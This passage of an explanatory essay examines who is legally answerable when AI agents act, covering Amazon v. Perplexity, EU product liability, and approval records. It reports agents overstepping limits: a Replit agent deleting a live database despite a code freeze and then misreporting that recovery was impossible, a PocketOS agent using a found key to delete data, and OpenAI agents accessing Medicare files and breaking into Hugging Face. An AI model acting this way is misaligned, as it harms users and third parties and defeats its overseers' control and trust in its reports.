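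The most relevant ruling on an agent's actions is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in March a district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems.

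The appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity's AI assistant accessing Amazon. It reasoned that the assistant "is a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court left this ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

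The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under this law and a similar Californian one. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and it noted that Amazon could still set terms for its own users. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for those users. He also thinks a company that steers its customers' agents enough might itself become the legal actor, but the court didn't say how much steering that would take.

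### Where the instrument view fits badly

The instrument view works when an agent does roughly what its user wanted. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes a harder case from a discussion paper by a Singapore working group. A woman tells her agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. A server is down and the agent cannot reach her data, so it breaks into the server and exposes other people's information. If the agent is only her instrument, the break-in counts as her act, even though she was asleep. If a human assistant had done it, she could say that he had gone far beyond his instructions, and the victims could sue him. The victims cannot sue software, so the loss has to fall on her, on a company somewhere in the chain, or on them.

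Mondaq suggests that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a kind of task without intervening may give it implied authority to continue. A court might therefore find that an office had authorised a class of suspensions because its caseworker kept clicking "approve", even if he did so only because he was tired.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that someone can still be held responsible when an AI agent acts independently and causes harm. As Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* explains, they separate an entity's legal status from the attribution of its acts. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and could likewise attribute an agent's conduct to a developer, deployer or user without treating the agent as a person. The factors Gervais and Nay suggest considering include how far the system departed from its instructions, whether it continued despite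 obstacles, and whether anyone can reconstruct what it did. Courts don't have to use this test, and it helps more in deciding whether to treat an act as intentional than in deciding which company should pay.

### What changes in Europe in December 2026

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove a defect instead of carelessness. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which the 1985 directive had left in doubt. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

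A developer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the software is still under the developer's control and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of a necessary security update. Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after it goes on sale, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that the machine had changed itself, as in Matthias's examples. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

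A third party's mistake does not reduce what the developer of a defective agent owes an injured person, so the developer could not limit its liability by showing that a caseworker mistakenly approved the action. The developer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to that person.

But the directive covers only certain harms to individuals: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover financial loss alone or a breach of privacy alone. The claimant who misses her rent would have no claim under the directive unless the episode also caused her one of the listed harms.

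The European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help people who sue over someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so that October. Fault-based claims still depend on each country's own law.

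The proposed directive's preamble excluded harm that followed from a person's own assessment when the AI had only advised. A company could have argued that a caseworker's click to approve the AI's recommendation took a case outside the directive, so courts would probably have had to decide how much assessment such a click involves.

### The benefits office after a hurried approval

Suppose the caseworker approves the suspension at ten to five, after looking at it for eight seconds. He could have prevented it by asking for the payslip, the manager by capping the queue, and the developer by showing six months of wages on the screen. Unlike asking for the payslip, the other two changes would also have protected every later claimant with back pay.

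The office held the authority. It authorized the agent to propose suspensions and the caseworker to refuse them, but the caseworker had no say in how many proposals he received.

The office also answers to the claimant. It has to restore her allowance, and she can challenge its decision without proving which employee was at fault. She would probably need a separate, harder claim to get compensation for a lost flat. The office may not be able to recover its costs from the AI provider. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Within the office, a manager investigating the error will find the caseworker's name in the log much sooner than any record of her own decision to assign him 200 cases a day.

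### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission. By his account, it deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

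Lemkin could have kept the agent away from live data, but Replit was better placed to prevent such losses for all its customers by separating test databases from live ones. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that separation after the incident.

A human contractor who deleted Lemkin's records against his instruction would have acted beyond his authority, and Lemkin could have sued him. If the agent was only Lemkin's tool, then Lemkin had destroyed his own records. His instruction had withdrawn the agent's permission to delete them, but the agent was still able to. In practice, Replit answered for the deletion. Masad apologised, called it unacceptable and offered a refund. No court decided whether the company had to do any of this.

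A similar failure followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a coding agent that was supposed to be working in a test environment found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database. The key gave the agent a power that nobody had meant to delegate to it.

### Files on a Medicare portal

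In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No user had approved anything, so there was no caseworker or customer to hold answerable instead of the company.

OpenAI was in the best position to prevent the incident because it could have limited what the agent was able to reach, and any authority the agent had over tools and networks came from OpenAI. The portal's operator might have protected the files better, but it had given the agent no authority and had no reason to expect its visit. The reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* is little help because it attributes the access to a user, and there was no user here.

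Companies have explained incidents of this kind more readily than they have been held liable for them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI acknowledged the break-in and blamed "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to Dickinson Wright. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue. A civil claim would most likely be for negligence and depend on whether the AI company took reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish that when software breaks in without human direction.

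On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Dickinson Wright says it would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack other systems. The bill would stop an American company from defending itself by arguing that no human did the hacking, though it would not answer every question about an Australian portal.

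### What makes an approval record evidence

When a reviewer has approved an action, who is answerable depends largely on what the office can prove about the approval. A name and a time show only that somebody clicked, so a record needs four things to show that the reviewer made a decision.

| The record should show | In the benefits office | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Suspend this claimant from Friday until a caseworker lifts the suspension | The agent changes the request after he approves it |
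| The information shown | A copy of the screen, and a list of the documents he opened | The payslip was one click away, but he never opened it |
| The time taken | Eight seconds, after 149 other approvals that day | He left the file open while he made coffee |
| The power to refuse | What happens if he refuses or doesn't answer, his targets, and the outcome of earlier refusals | The screen has a "refuse" button that nobody dares to use |

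A log of clicks can supply most of the evidence for the first three, but evidence of the power to refuse has to come from staffing records, instructions and testimony. Howarth (2026), in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, warns that a log can be technically detailed and still fail to show how authority passed from one party to another.

Such a record can help or harm either side. If the caseworker had eight seconds and no payslip, the record would help him show that he had no fair chance to judge, but if he had the payslip open for twelve minutes, it would help the office show that he did.

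*Moffatt* suggests that an office could weaken its own case by keeping only the reviewer's name and the time of the review. Air Canada gave no evidence of the correct fare, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal inferred that any evidence it had would not have supported its case. But a court can draw that inference more easily about a document that an office has withheld than about one it never made. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, but it doesn't explicitly require a benefits agent's log to include what the reviewer saw.

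### Should a hurried signature carry liability?

The three views differ on whether a signature should carry liability when the conditions made judgement unlikely. There is a serious case that it should. Courts routinely hold people to contracts they signed without reading. If haste were a complete excuse, reviewers would have less reason to slow down or to tell their managers that they couldn't cope, and nobody could rely on an approval. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

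The argument against starts from the premise that liability can prevent harm only if it falls on someone who can do something about the cause. With the invented figures used earlier, the day's wrong suspensions would do 12,000 euros of harm if none were caught. One caseworker who skims every case prevents 15 per cent of it. Five with enough time prevent half, which saves another 4,200 euros a day for 1,600 euros in extra wages. An office that has to pay for its errors would hire the other four, but one that can leave the loss with the caseworker or the claimants saves 1,600 euros a day by not hiring them. The caseworker can't hire anyone, and he couldn't pay for the 10,200 euros of harm that remain each day.

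People who want a person to decide each consequential action would hold the signer responsible only if the signer had the information, time and power to decide, as laws on human review increasingly require. Those who put the duty on builders and institutions would go further and hold the deployer or developer liable for creating conditions in which nobody could judge well. Green would require an agency to prove that its oversight works before using a system, so much of the argument about those conditions would happen earlier. Those who prefer limits set in advance would give the most weight to the signature of the manager who granted the authority.

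Under one possible compromise between these positions, the office would always answer to the claimant, and a signature would count against the caseworker only if the record showed that he had a real chance to refuse. Planted errors could provide some of the evidence. If competent staff catch only 5 per cent of them at the office's normal pace, a court would have good reason to doubt that any one approval at that pace was a judgement. The tests could not establish what catch rate is high enough to make blame fair.

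Courts may settle parts of the question of who is answerable before legislators do. The lawsuit over Cigna's batch denials could decide whether a doctor's signature satisfies a promise that a doctor will evaluate a claim. A tort case against a company like Perplexity could show when an agent's maker is responsible for what a customer's agent does. A case like the Medicare one could settle whose intent counts when there is no customer.

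Legislators could also create a legal presumption that the deployer made the decision unless the deployer produces a record with all four elements. The rule should cover standing permissions as well as single approvals. Otherwise an office could avoid it by replacing the caseworker's 200 hurried approvals with one hurried standing permission from the manager.
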